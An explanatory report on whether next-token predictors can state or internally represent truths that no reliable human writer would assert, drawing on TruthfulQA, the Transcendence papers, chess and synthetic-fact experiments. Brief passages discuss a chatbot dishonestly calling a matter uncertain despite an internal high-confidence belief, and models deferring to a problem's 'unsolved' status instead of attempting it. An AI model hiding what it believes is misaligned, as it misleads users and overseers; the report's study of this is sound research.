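# Superhuman knowledge and the difference between what is true and what a reliable writer would say

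## How truth and the word of a reliable writer come apart

A language model is a computer program that takes a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train it as a next-token predictor on an enormous quantity of human writing, repeatedly adjusting it so that it gives more probability to the token that really came next. Companies that sell chatbots usually then train it further, using human ratings of its answers among other things.

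The prediction stage doesn't reward truth itself. A predictor can still seem truthful, because much of its training text came from knowledgeable people, and an accurate guess at what they would write next is usually true. But the training text may also contain enough scattered evidence to establish a fact that no human author would state, because nobody has put the evidence together. Would the predictor state that fact? If not, would the model still represent it internally? Both questions matter to anyone who hopes to consult machines that know more than their users, since a machine that reports only what a reliable person would say offers little that reliable people don't, apart from speed.

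### What a predictor learns

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives the formal definition in one line: a language model is a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) over the next token xᵢ, given the tokens before it. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually occurred. The world appears in neither expression. It gets in by way of authors. In Andreas's account of where text comes from, an agent with certain beliefs and desires forms an intention to communicate something, and the intention produces an utterance. The training data are a sample of utterances, and the model is a smoothed copy of their distribution. On this account a fact can affect the text only by first affecting what somebody believes or wants. (Andreas admits that he is simplifying. Some text comes out of automated processes that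 have no beliefs at all.)

Predicting what someone will say still requires some understanding of their beliefs. If a passage opens with the claim that rutabagas are sentient, a good predictor of the rest must work out what else an author who believes that is likely to believe, even though the belief is false and rare.

Andreas built a toy case to show this inference at work. He imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article lists things its single author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small neural network to predict them, without labels for author type. When he sampled new articles from the network, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type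 author, and 36% only with an O-type author, close to the equal thirds of the original. The network's internal state also encoded the author's type. A simple linear classifier that read this state at the fifth token identified the author type of unseen articles with 98% accuracy. When Andreas fixed the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

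So the network had learned to tell authors apart and to continue in the manner of each. The toy case cannot show whether it had learned anything about the truth of the propositions, because only the author's type influences the text.

The same mechanism explains why the wording of a prompt matters so much. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3, a large model from OpenAI, a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf dropped together in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, Pat predicted in the model's continuation that the two would fall at the same rate. When it described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, Pat predicted that the ball would land first, and the continuation added that this was incorrect because a vacuum chamber contains no air resistance. The second continuation kept Pat's point of view separate from the narrator's. But the narrator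 is also a source, and the model gave the correct physics in the voice of the sort of person who writes explanations of physics.

### Two different probabilities

By a source, then, let us mean the person, institution or kind of writer that produced a text, or that the model infers to have produced it. If a predictor works roughly as Andreas describes, the probability that it gives to an assertion of some claim X, after a context c, is a weighted average over sources S:

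P(the text asserts X | c) = Σ P(S | c) × P(S asserts X | c)

The last factor is the **source-conditioned likelihood** of X, the probability that a given source would assert X. A prompt changes the weights P(S | c), making some sources more probable as the author and others less probable.

The probability that X is true, given the evidence, can differ from the probability that a reliable writer would say X. A source may be mistaken about X, or lying. It may think X is probable but not say so until it is sure. It may also find X too obvious to mention; astronomers are certain that their observatories have floors but almost never write it in their papers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, build this distinction into the notation of their training data. They turn an ordinary sentence from a book or website into a record that a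 certain source asserted a certain claim, which they call a communication act, and this record can be accurate even when the claim is false.

Confusing the two probabilities does no harm when the sources are good and address the question. Researchers have therefore looked for the difference where many sources are bad.

### Why misconceptions are a weak test

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known attempt to measure the difference between what is true and what people write. It has 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The questions are meant to elicit "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that have a high likelihood on the training text. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis. Many people have written this, so a model that predicts what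 people write is likely to repeat it.

Lin and colleagues found that the same network gave true answers more or less often depending on the author its prompt implied. With a neutral prompt made of trivia questions, the largest GPT-3 gave true answers 20.4% of the time. The figure was 58.1% when the prompt presented the answers as those of a Professor Smith, who had instructions to research carefully and avoid common myths, and 12.5% when the prompt gave examples of a conspiracy theorist answering questions. The professor's score overstates the improvement, because his instructions also told him to reply "I have no comment" unless he was completely certain, and Lin and colleagues counted that reply as true. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. The conspiracy theorist prompt gives a cleaner comparison, because it produced substantive answers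 just as often as the neutral prompt did. With it, the share of true and informative answers fell to 10.9%.

The other result is that the largest GPT-3 model gave only 20.4% true answers, compared with 37.0% for the smallest, even though larger models are better predictors. On control questions, which changed one to three words to remove the misconception, larger models did better, as they do on most tasks. The extra capacity seems to have gone into matching what people write more closely, including their superstitions. This result is now dated. Lin and colleagues already reported that some models with further training or better-filtered data had begun to improve with size again. *AI Deception* (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored below 60% on the multiple-choice version and concluded that imitating text and modelling the world are different goals. *Safetywashing* (2024) raised the suspicion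 that truthfulness benchmarks of this kind merely track general capability.

The test has a more basic limitation, which higher scores cannot remove. Lin and colleagues took the true answers from Wikipedia or another source listed with the question, and they describe their standard of truth as close to that of Wikipedia or a scientific article. A human participant with internet access and a suggested two minutes per question gave true answers 94% of the time. Every question therefore has an informed writer who has publicly given the right answer. A predictor that had learned to continue as that writer would could score full marks without any concern for truth. The test can distinguish truth from popular belief, but not from what the best source would say.

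Looking inside the model does not remove the difficulty if the questions stay the same. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that truthful writers resemble one another enough for a model to represent them as a group, a truthful persona, and to write as that persona when the context suggests it. The evidence includes probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, which could predict whether the coming answer would be truthful. The paper's main argument leaves open whether the probes detect truth or the superficial features that go with truthful text. Both possibilities predict the same results on questions that the reliable writers all answer correctly.

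In this report, **superhuman knowledge** means claims that a model has good grounds to hold true and that no existing human source would assert. When such a claim is true, the truth differs from what a reliable writer would say. A claim that even one expert would make does not qualify, since a predictor might reach it by imitating her. A claim still qualifies if a crank who asserts things at random would occasionally make it, because he would assert the opposite just as readily and so his word carries no information.

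### An illustration: three specialists

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the odds on a medical claim, X, are 1:1 before anyone does any research. Three specialists are in fields that do not read one another's work. Each has one finding that is four times as probable if X is true as if X is false. Once you know whether X is true, learning one finding does not help you guess the others. All three specialists follow the professional custom of asserting a claim only when they are at least 95% confident of it.

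Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio for each finding. A specialist who knows one finding goes from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%, and does not assert X. Two specialists who pooled their findings would reach 16:1, about 94.1%, which is still just too low for them to assert it. Nobody has read all three papers, but someone who had would reach 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, about 98.5%, and would assert X.

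The predictor's training text, however, included all three. If it is given the opening of a new paper by one of the specialists, up to the words "We conclude that", it should predict a hedge, because the specialist will write that her result is suggestive or that X merits further study. A predictor that puts 95% on some hedge of this sort has a loss of about 0.05 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.95) when the hedge appears. A predictor that follows the evidence and puts 64/65 on a flat assertion of X has at most 1/65 left for the hedge, so its loss is at least ln 65, or about 4.2. Training therefore strongly favours the first predictor. The low probability it gives to the assertion is correct as an estimate of what the specialist will write, but a reader would be wrong to take it as the probability that X is true.

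Choosing a better author from those available does not help either. For the knuckle question, one can reword the prompt to shift the weight to a doctor, whose source-conditioned likelihood for the true answer is high. Here that likelihood is low for every existing specialist, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. One might try a prompt that introduces a reviewer who has read all three papers. No such reviewer exists in this field, but reviewers in other fields assert what the pooled evidence supports. We cannot tell from the arithmetic whether a predictor would carry their habit over to a field that has never had a reviewer, and much of the disagreement depends on the answer.

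Real cases are less favorable than this example in at least two ways. First, real findings share instruments, assumptions and mistakes, which lowers the 64:1 odds. If the three findings were really one measurement reported three times, the odds would be only 4:1. Second, a network trained on all three papers might store the findings separately and never combine them. It would then contain the evidence for X, as a library might, without having worked out what that evidence shows together.

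### Grades of superhuman knowledge

The specialists' claim is the easiest kind to handle. Once anyone states X, people can lay the three papers side by side and multiply the odds. This is **checkable** knowledge, which nobody has stated but which humans can check as soon as somebody does. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. Astronomers inferred the existence and position of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had identified the planet by observation. In September 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the right region and found it about one degree from the calculated position. If a machine had produced the calculation before any astronomer did, one night's work would have been enough to confirm it.

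**Uncheckable** knowledge is also unstated, and stating it would not help, because people cannot tell whether it is right. Friedl and colleagues imagine an AI system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Someone asks whether the sun was shining. No instrument recorded this, but sunshine affects the measurements, so a good enough model of the weather could infer the answer. The people asking could not check it against any observation of the sun. Information that a model has but its questioners cannot observe or check is called latent knowledge. A model can have such knowledge even when people have all the same data. In another example from Friedl and colleagues, a drone and its operator receive the same stream of laser distance readings. The operator cannot interpret the readings, but the drone's software can use them to estimate the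 shapes of nearby objects.

The border between checkable and uncheckable moves with our instruments, as Galle's telescope shows, and it also depends on patience and money.

Finally, there may be **inexpressible** knowledge, which has no translation into human concepts. The literature mostly avoids it. Friedl and colleagues assume for their proofs that the developers and the machine divide the world into the same variables. They list this assumption as a limitation and remark that without it even the meaning of an honest answer becomes unclear. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network's non-verbal representations could contain beliefs that no statement in their system expresses. A predictor of human text would be unlikely to state such beliefs. The boundary of this category isn't firm, though, because people coin new concepts. Schoolchildren now describe traits as recessive, for example,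 which nobody could have done in 1700.

### Stating, representing, and being honest

It is easy to confuse whether a predictor expresses X with whether it represents the truth of X. It **expresses** X if, under some reasonable prompt, it gives high probability to text that asserts X. It **represents** the truth of X if some internal state tracks whether X is true, rather than whether anyone would assert it. Internal states can be studied separately from the output. In his encyclopedia experiment, Andreas used a classifier to read the author's type from the network's activations.

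In the specialists' case, a network could easily represent X without expressing it. The truth of X presumably affects other things that people write, such as how the specialists' next experiments come out. The network might therefore combine the three findings to predict those results, yet still continue every specialist's paper with the usual hedge. If it never combines the findings, it neither represents X nor expresses it. The network fails to state X in both cases, so that failure tells us little about whether it represents X.

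Truthfulness also differs from honesty, a distinction that *Truthful AI* (2021) drew early on. Friedl and colleagues define an answer as **truthful** if it gives the actual value of the thing asked about, and **honest** if it gives the value that is most probable according to the answerer's own model of the world. If the wind gauge at a weather station has jammed and the system has no way of knowing it, its report of no wind is honest but, on a windy day, false. A system could also be truthful by luck while reporting the opposite of what it believed. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a capable enough system's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones when it is in a position to guess correctly. That would be a good reason to want honesty from a machine whose answers we cannot check.

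But a system can be honest or dishonest only if it has beliefs. Andreas argues that when a model is trained on text by authors who contradict one another, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to have a belief about any proposition; only the individual authors it simulates have beliefs. If he is right, a pure predictor can be truthful or untruthful, but it cannot yet be called honest or dishonest. *AI Deception* avoids this problem by counting imitation as deceptive whenever it systematically causes false beliefs in others, regardless of the system's internal states. However, if some internal state of the network does put X at 98.5%, the network has a belief of sorts, and a chatbot built on it is dishonest if it tells a user that the matter is uncertain. A human simulator, which answers every question with what its human evaluators would believe, would give that same dishonest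 answer.

There are four views on whether a predictor of human text could state or represent such a claim, with or without a change in its training.

1. A predictor of human writers cannot go beyond them, because each of its outputs imitates some writer, and a claim that no writer would assert gets a low probability however good the evidence for it.
2. A predictor can state what none of its sources would, because it can combine what they separately know, or continue the text of an author better informed than any who exists.
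3. A capable predictor will represent the truth internally even when it never states it, because what is true helps to predict what people write, and researchers may be able to read that representation directly.
4. Developers should change the training, as Bengio and colleagues propose, so that the model treats facts as hidden causes of what people write and one can ask it for the probability of X itself.

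## The view that a predictor of human writers cannot go beyond them

The case for this view was first based on human error, and later on human ignorance as well. In 2021 *Truthful AI* argued that a system trained to write as people do will reproduce their errors. It gave examples from GPT-3, which answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck and that humans typically use 10% of their brains. GPT-3 also placed the closest supermarket on the corner of Main Street and Elm Street, which may be right for some Americans but was wrong for the people asking, who were in Oxford.

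These errors differ from mistakes in arithmetic. When GPT-3 got a sum wrong, it also failed as a predictor, since most people who write out sums get them right. A larger model would probably be better at both arithmetic and prediction. But when GPT-3 repeated the superstition about mirrors, it was predicting well, so there is no reason to expect greater size alone to fix the error. *Truthful AI* called this argument speculative. It also conceded that larger models would gain a better implicit grasp of what makes claims true, and that the right prompt or a little further training might make use of it.

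According to a footnote in the same paper, people are not in GPT-3's position, so they say "I don't know" in different contexts from those in which GPT-3 should. The worry was that GPT-3 would answer confidently where people know something and it does not. The same mismatch also causes the opposite error, because a model that copies people's admissions of ignorance will answer "nobody knows" even when it has evidence that people lack.

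### Why asking for the truth is not enough

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains why asking a predictor for the truth does not reliably produce it. Given a prompt with the instruction "only make true statements", a predictor estimates what usually comes after such text. True statements do not always come after it, because some people lie when told to be truthful and others are mistaken.

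The instruction shifts the weighted average over sources towards careful writers. It may also make a given writer more candid, but it cannot give her information she lacks. Even a completely truthful specialist who had only one of the three findings would write that her result is suggestive.

Reliable writers also have habits that have little to do with truth. Bengio and colleagues point out that experts are often underconfident and novices overconfident. A professional football pundit may hedge to protect his reputation, while someone who knows nothing about football is certain that the team with the star player will win. A model that imitates the pundit copies his hedging along with his expertise. They propose training a model on a different objective, so that it estimates whether statements are true. They still think an imitator can exceed humans in some respects. A model trained on nearly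 all written text has more breadth than any one person, and software can search, and copy itself, much faster than people can. The view discussed here concerns only what such a model will assert.

### The average of the experts

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a limit of this kind. They imagine k experts, where expert i gives the answer y to an input x with probability fᵢ(y | x). For each input in the training data, one expert picked uniformly at random supplies the answer. The data therefore follow the mixture

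f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x).

The model, f̂, minimises its average loss on these data. With unlimited data and a free choice of function, the loss is lowest when the model matches the mixture, so f̂ = f̄. Suppose two experts answer the same yes-or-no questions, and on each question one is right 70% of the time and the other 60%. In the data, 65% of the answers to any question are right. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 65% has an average loss of 0.647. A model that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.874, because the wrong answer still appears 35% of the time and adds a large loss each time. The training objective thus penalises the second model for giving the right answer a higher probability than its frequency in the experts' answers.

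Now let r(x, y) be a reward for giving answer y to input x, say 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let R(f) be the average reward when we draw answers with the probabilities in f. R multiplies each reward by a probability and adds up the results, so it is linear in f, and the reward of an average is the average of the rewards:

R(f̂) = R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ).

This is Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 1. A model trained on the two experts is right 65% of the time, five points less than the better expert. The result applies to unmodified sampling, which draws each answer with the probability the model assigns to it. Low-temperature sampling, which favours the most likely answers, can beat the best expert. Zhang and colleagues attribute that gain to the removal of errors and say it is not evidence that a model could devise solutions beyond a human expert.

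In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed the same limit in a real network. They invented a large web of facts about fictional entities and gave each simulated expert a copy with a fixed share of the facts corrupted. They then trained GPT-2, a small, older model, on the experts' paragraphs. With unmodified sampling, the model's accuracy stayed close to the share of facts that each expert had right.

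The proof needs the experts to be equally likely to supply any given answer, to face the same inputs, and to produce unlimited data. None of this describes the internet, where lawyers write more about law than chemists do. Abreu and colleagues worked out what follows for two experts, a and b. Write g(a | x) for the share of the text on input x that comes from a, and rₓ(a) for a's average reward on that input. The mixture can beat both experts only if

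E[(rₓ(a) − rₓ(b)) × (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0,

which is to say that the experts tend to write more on the subjects where they are better. To put invented numbers on it, suppose a lawyer is right 90% of the time on law and 40% on chemistry, and a chemist the reverse. On a test that is half law and half chemistry each scores 65%. If each writes 80% of the text on her own subject, the mixture is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% of the time on both halves, and comfortably beats its sources.

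That weakens the view less than it seems to. On law alone, the mixture's 80% is still below the lawyer's 90%. The model has gained breadth, which is useful in a general adviser but doesn't help with a claim that neither woman would make. The mixture's probability of giving a particular answer to a question is still a weighted average of theirs. If the lawyer would assert X 1% of the time and the chemist never would, the mixture will assert X at most 1% of the time, however the writing is divided between them.

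The limit on unstated claims therefore holds without assuming equal shares or common inputs, but it does depend on unlimited data. A real network receives prompts unlike anything in its training text, and on those prompts the data do not force its output to match any average of experts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their framework assumes that test conditions match training conditions, and they would have to drop that assumption to cover composition or reasoning.

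### What a reliable writer says about an open question

Suppose a question is open, but a model has the evidence to settle it. Reliable writers would say that the answer is unknown. If they do so 99% of the time, a model that now puts 90% on "unknown" will move toward 99% as it gets better at predicting them. The most probability it can put on the true answer then falls from 10% to 1%, even though it has the evidence for it. Prompting the model to answer as an expert, like the professor in the *TruthfulQA* prompt, makes this worse, because an expert is the person most likely to say that an open question is unresolved.

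Something like this seems to happen in mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, in late 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price began giving GPT-5.2 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They found that the model made little progress if they told it the answer wasn't known. Barreto described their solution as "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is." Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that other mathematicians have had similar experiences, with models citing humans' failed attempts instead of looking for a new proof. When OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol work on the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks of points and lines, the prompt told the model not to dismiss the problem as unsolved.

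In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 200 conjectures sampled from recent mathematics papers. In the first round, many responses seemed to dwell on the literature and the status of the conjecture instead of working on the problem. For later rounds, the researchers switched off web search and told the models not to discuss the conjecture's status in the literature.

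I would not rely heavily on these reports as evidence about prediction, because the chatbots had further training after the prediction stage, and some of that training may have rewarded caution. Jenne and colleagues also suspected that their own request for precise citations, together with web search, had made the problem worse. Still, the reports show that a model's first reply to an open question can be a poor guide to what it could produce.

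### The trouble with bolder writers

Prompting a model to imitate a bolder writer does not recover the truths a reliable writer would leave out if the bolder writer is only guessing. A model might have the evidence to settle 50 of 1,000 open yes-or-no questions. If it imitates the reliable writer, it answers "unknown" to all 1,000, so it asserts nothing false but omits 50 truths. If it imitates a writer who always picks a side, it asserts 1,000 answers. But that writer lacks the model's evidence, and if he is guessing, he is right about half the time, including on those 50 questions. A perfect imitation of him is right equally often, so the model makes about 500 false assertions, and a reader still cannot tell which 50 questions it could have settled.

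The useful author would be bold on those 50 questions and hold back on the other 950. No human writer fits this description, because no human has the evidence that separates the two groups.

Prompts for mathematics explicitly ask for boldness. Adam Spencer's *AI solves 50 year old maths problem in one hour* quotes this line from OpenAI's prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture: "Assume for purposes of this task that a complete affirmative proof exists". Given this instruction, a faithful imitator of confident writers would have offered a proof whether or not the conjecture was true. The model's proof appears to be sound, which counts against the strictest form of the view, since confident human writers had not managed one in about fifty years. However, the model's further training may account for the difference.

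Mathematicians can prompt models boldly because they can check the proofs, though this takes a lot of checking. Jenne and colleagues let their models return a verdict of "unresolved", but the models still offered a proof or counterexample for about 60% of the conjectures. Between 15% and 20% of those from the first two rounds then failed a check by a fresh copy of the same model, and no expert verified the rest. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems in which only one or two percent succeeded. (In some of the failed attempts the model presumably said it had no solution, so the failure rate is not a rate of false claims.) Where knowledge can't be checked, bold prompting would leave us with many assertions and no way to choose among them.

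### What the limit does not reach

Proposition 1 limits the average quality of a sample, not the quality of the best of many samples. If an expert would find a valid proof in one attempt out of a thousand, a perfect imitation of her has the same chance on each attempt. Nobody can ask her to try 5,000 times, but running a model that many times is possible, though expensive. The chance of at least one valid proof in 5,000 independent attempts is above 99%. Someone still has to recognise the valid proof, so this again helps only with checkable knowledge.

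The proof also doesn't address how the network arrives at its probabilities. It uses the fact that the network's output equals the average of the experts, which can be true of networks that work very differently inside. Suppose a shopkeeper never tells anyone what he pays for his stock but always charges a quarter more than he paid. A model that learns to predict his price tags from news of harvests and shipping may well learn to estimate his costs, although no tag shows them. Sampling from the model would still produce only price tags. The chess-playing network that Zhang and colleagues trained shows a hint of the same thing. Its internal states partly grouped positions by the probability of winning, although its training text contained only moves and final results.

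## The view that a predictor can state what none of its sources would

Proposition 1 ties a model to the average of its experts only if a program draws each answer with exactly the probability that the model gives it. A program can sharpen the probabilities first. It picks a number τ, the temperature, raises every probability to the power 1/τ, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At τ = 1 this changes nothing. Below 1 the likelier answers gain at the expense of the rest, and as τ approaches 0 the likeliest answer takes everything. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which has the same limit.)

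### From an average to a vote

Suppose two experts choose among the answers A, B and C, and B is right. The first expert gives A 55% of the time and B 45%. The second gives C 55% of the time and B 45%. Their mixture gives A 27.5%, B 45% and C 27.5%, so a model that samples from it unchanged is right 45% of the time, like each expert. Lowering the temperature τ favors B, the most likely answer in the mixture because it is the only one both experts give. The model is right 57% of the time at τ = 0.5 and 98.6% of the time at τ = 0.1.

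Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote. Each expert in effect splits one vote among the answers in proportion to how often she would give each, and the answer with the largest total wins, even with less than half of the votes.

By Proposition 2, the vote beats the best expert at a low enough temperature if and only if the mixture's most likely answers receive more reward on average than the best expert does. This is because the sharpened model's reward approaches the reward of those top answers as the temperature τ goes to 0.

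Proposition 3 applies this to a single expert. She knows the best answer but, with probability ρ, picks at random from the |Y| possible answers, so that

f(y | x) = ρ/|Y| + (1 − ρ) f\*(y | x),

where f\* always gives the best answer. With four options and ρ = 0.4, she is right 70% of the time and gives each wrong answer 10% of the time. The right answer is still the likeliest on every question, so a model trained on her alone would make no mistakes at a low enough temperature.

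Proposition 4 assumes k experts, each perfect on her own subject and guessing on the others, and a test that covers at least two subjects. With ten experts and four options per question, the right answer gets 10% of the vote from the expert who knows it and a quarter of the other 90% from those who guess, for a total of 32.5%. Each wrong answer gets 22.5%. The vote therefore picks the right answer on all ten subjects, while each expert scores only 32.5% on a test that covers them evenly.

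This depends on the guesses being scattered. Suppose the nine experts who don't know the answer share a misconception, which they give 40% of the time, and give each of the other three options 20% of the time. The misconception now gets 36% of the vote and the truth 28%. The vote is wrong on every question, so the model does worse than any of its sources.

Voting also gives the wrong result for the three specialists. Their separate findings together make claim X 98.5% probable, but all of them hedge. If a model gives the hedge a probability of 95% and a flat assertion of X the other 5%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the hedge to 99.7%. Voting can recover a claim that some sources make and others miss, but none of the specialists asserts X.

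### What the chess networks did

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory in 2024 on small networks of 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The training text came from about a billion games people played on the chess website Lichess between January and October 2023, written move by move in standard notation. The researchers did not give the networks a board, the rules or the players' ratings. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. To rate each network, they had it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. A network that failed to write a legal move in five tries lost the game.

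At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. They exceeded their caps only at a low temperature. The network capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at all.

Most of the gain came from a few positions. For the network capped at 1000, the low temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment. If different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes the blunders and keeps the good moves that most players would have found.

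That would also explain the third network. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that the same is not true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. They found that, in positions that came up often, moves were most varied among players rated up to 1000, less varied among those rated up to 1300, and least varied among those rated up to 1500. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because it rests on three networks and the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique.

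A game is also a chain of moves. Many weak players might have found any given move the network made, but hardly any would have found them all. The same could happen with a long argument. If writers get each of 40 steps right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, only 1.5% of them get every step right. A vote at every step would get all 40 right as long as the right step was the most popular one each time, so voting could produce a conclusion that almost no source would reach. Zhang and colleagues don't claim anything this ambitious for their networks. Voting also wouldn't help the specialists, because in their case nobody takes the step of combining the findings.

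### Experts who know different things

Abreu and colleagues divide the ways a model can outdo its sources into denoising, selection and generalization. They tested all three on their invented web of about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts connecting them.

Denoising also works like a vote. When an expert was wrong about a fact, the researchers replaced the correct entity with another of the same type, such as a different country, chosen independently for each expert. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model reached over 80% accuracy at temperature 0. About 80 of the experts are wrong about any given fact, but their errors are spread over many answers, so the correct answer given by the other 20 is the most common.

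Selection works even if people share the same errors, provided that they write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert an accuracy, s, on each cluster. An expert wrote down a fact from a cluster with probability αs + (1 − α). At α = 0 experts write about every cluster equally often, and at α = 1 their probability of writing about a fact equals their accuracy on its cluster. With many experts and α close to 1, the model was almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. This is the case of the lawyer and the chemist on a larger scale, and at least one expert still knew each fact the model gave.

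Generalization is the only mode in which the model answers a question that no expert could. Suppose one expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider heads the government there. Neither expert can say who heads the government of the place where Glimmerhold died, because the answer requires both facts.

For this test Abreu and colleagues used a larger network, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. They trained it on six million paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 sentences that each combined two facts known to the same expert. They asked it roughly 65,000 questions that combined facts known to different experts. The network got 34% right. Simple shortcuts, such as naming whichever entity of the right type most often goes with the second relation, would have scored about 20%. The network had learned the single facts almost perfectly, so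 it failed mainly at combining them.

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of combined sentences in training. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised it to 37%, but rewording the combined sentences made no difference. The largest gain, to over 60%, came when the researchers trained the network to write the intermediate entity, here Galadron Abyss, before the final answer. No expert would have given that final answer, but some expert knows each separate step, so writing out the steps turns generalization into selection, as Abreu and colleagues point out.

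Their explanation for why a network would learn to combine facts at all is that combining can be simpler than memorizing. A table of combined facts needs one entry for each training example. A table of single facts, plus a rule for looking things up twice, needs one entry for each single fact and some fixed extra cost for the rule. If a network prefers the simpler solution, it should therefore learn the rule once

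number of combined examples ≥ number of single facts + fixed cost.

In the experiment, the left side was 80,000 and there were 54,500 single facts, leaving room for a fixed overhead of up to 25,500 entries. On this account, the network should probably have learned the rule and answered nearly every question, but without the intermediate step it missed about two-thirds of them. Evidently, either real networks are less biased toward simplicity than is assumed in the argument, or the double lookup is much harder for a network than for a table.

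The result bears on whether a predictor could write as a reviewer of all three specialists' papers by carrying over the habits of reviewers in other fields. The combined sentences in training correspond to those reviewers' writing, and the network sometimes carried the habit over. But the test was easier than the specialists' case because none of the simulated experts ever wrote that a question was open, so the network had no hedges to imitate. Its facts were also certain, so it did not have to weigh one uncertain finding against another.

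### Text as a record of events

Text also records what happened. A newspaper reporter takes the winner of an election from the count, whatever she expected the day before. In Andreas's account, the result still affects the text through somebody's beliefs. But here the belief follows the result so closely that anyone predicting what she will write has to predict who will win.

This view is central to the account of language models that Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues give in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They compare the procedure that collects training text to a camera pointed at the world. To predict what the camera will show, a model needs some representation of the things in front of it. They think it implausible that a highly capable model could simulate only a text's author, since what people write depends so much on their surroundings. They expect such a model to represent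 the author's immediate surroundings in some detail and distant things more roughly.

In the specialists' case, suppose someone runs a large trial to settle X, and such trials report the right result 95% of the time. The prompt is the trial's report up to the sentence that states the result. A model that has pooled the three findings assigns X a probability of 98.5%, so it should assign a probability of 0.985 × 0.95 + 0.015 × 0.05, or about 93.6%, to the report confirming X. A model that uses only one finding assigns 80% to X and 77% to confirmation. Averaged over the possible results, the first model's loss is about 0.24 and the second's is about 0.34. Training therefore favours the model that pools the evidence, whereas it favoured the hedge when the prompt was the opening of a specialist's paper.

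A predictor can therefore give high probability to an assertion that no writer would make today, if the prompt describes a writer who has just found out. Its answer is the probability that X will be reported, so it also reflects misprints, fraud and results that people choose not to publish. A worse limitation is that this method only works for checkable knowledge, because somebody has to observe the outcome and write it down. Hubinger and colleagues state that such a model can't provide information that had no way of entering its training data. For example, no article will ever report whether the sun was shining on a day when nobody recorded it.

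*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with models at guessing the next token in passages from the web. The 60 participants made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even a network with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people who spent about five hours on the task did no better than the rest. The gap shrank considerably on whole words, so some of it came from the unfamiliar way models split text into tokens or from the kinds of token involved.

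The training task doesn't limit a model to a human level of prediction, because the model learns from the text itself and not from readers' guesses about it. But the author of each passage knew what she was going to write, so a model can predict it better than any reader without knowing anything that she didn't. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) attributes the models' advantage to memory. A child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model predicts Tupelo, and many readers can't. A model also keeps exact track of words that appeared many pages earlier. These abilities explain much of its success at prediction, but they only give it facts that somebody had already written.

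The same difficulty affects any test on past events. If a model correctly completes the report of an old trial, the result may have appeared elsewhere in its training text. Only a test on events later than the training text can show that the model worked out a result.

### A prompt full of correct answers

Another argument for this view uses a hypothetical list of very hard questions, each followed by its correct answer. No human knows these answers, but a certain model has enough evidence to answer the questions. If the list ends with one more question of the same kind, a sufficiently good predictor should continue with the correct answer, because a text that has been right so many times will probably be right again.

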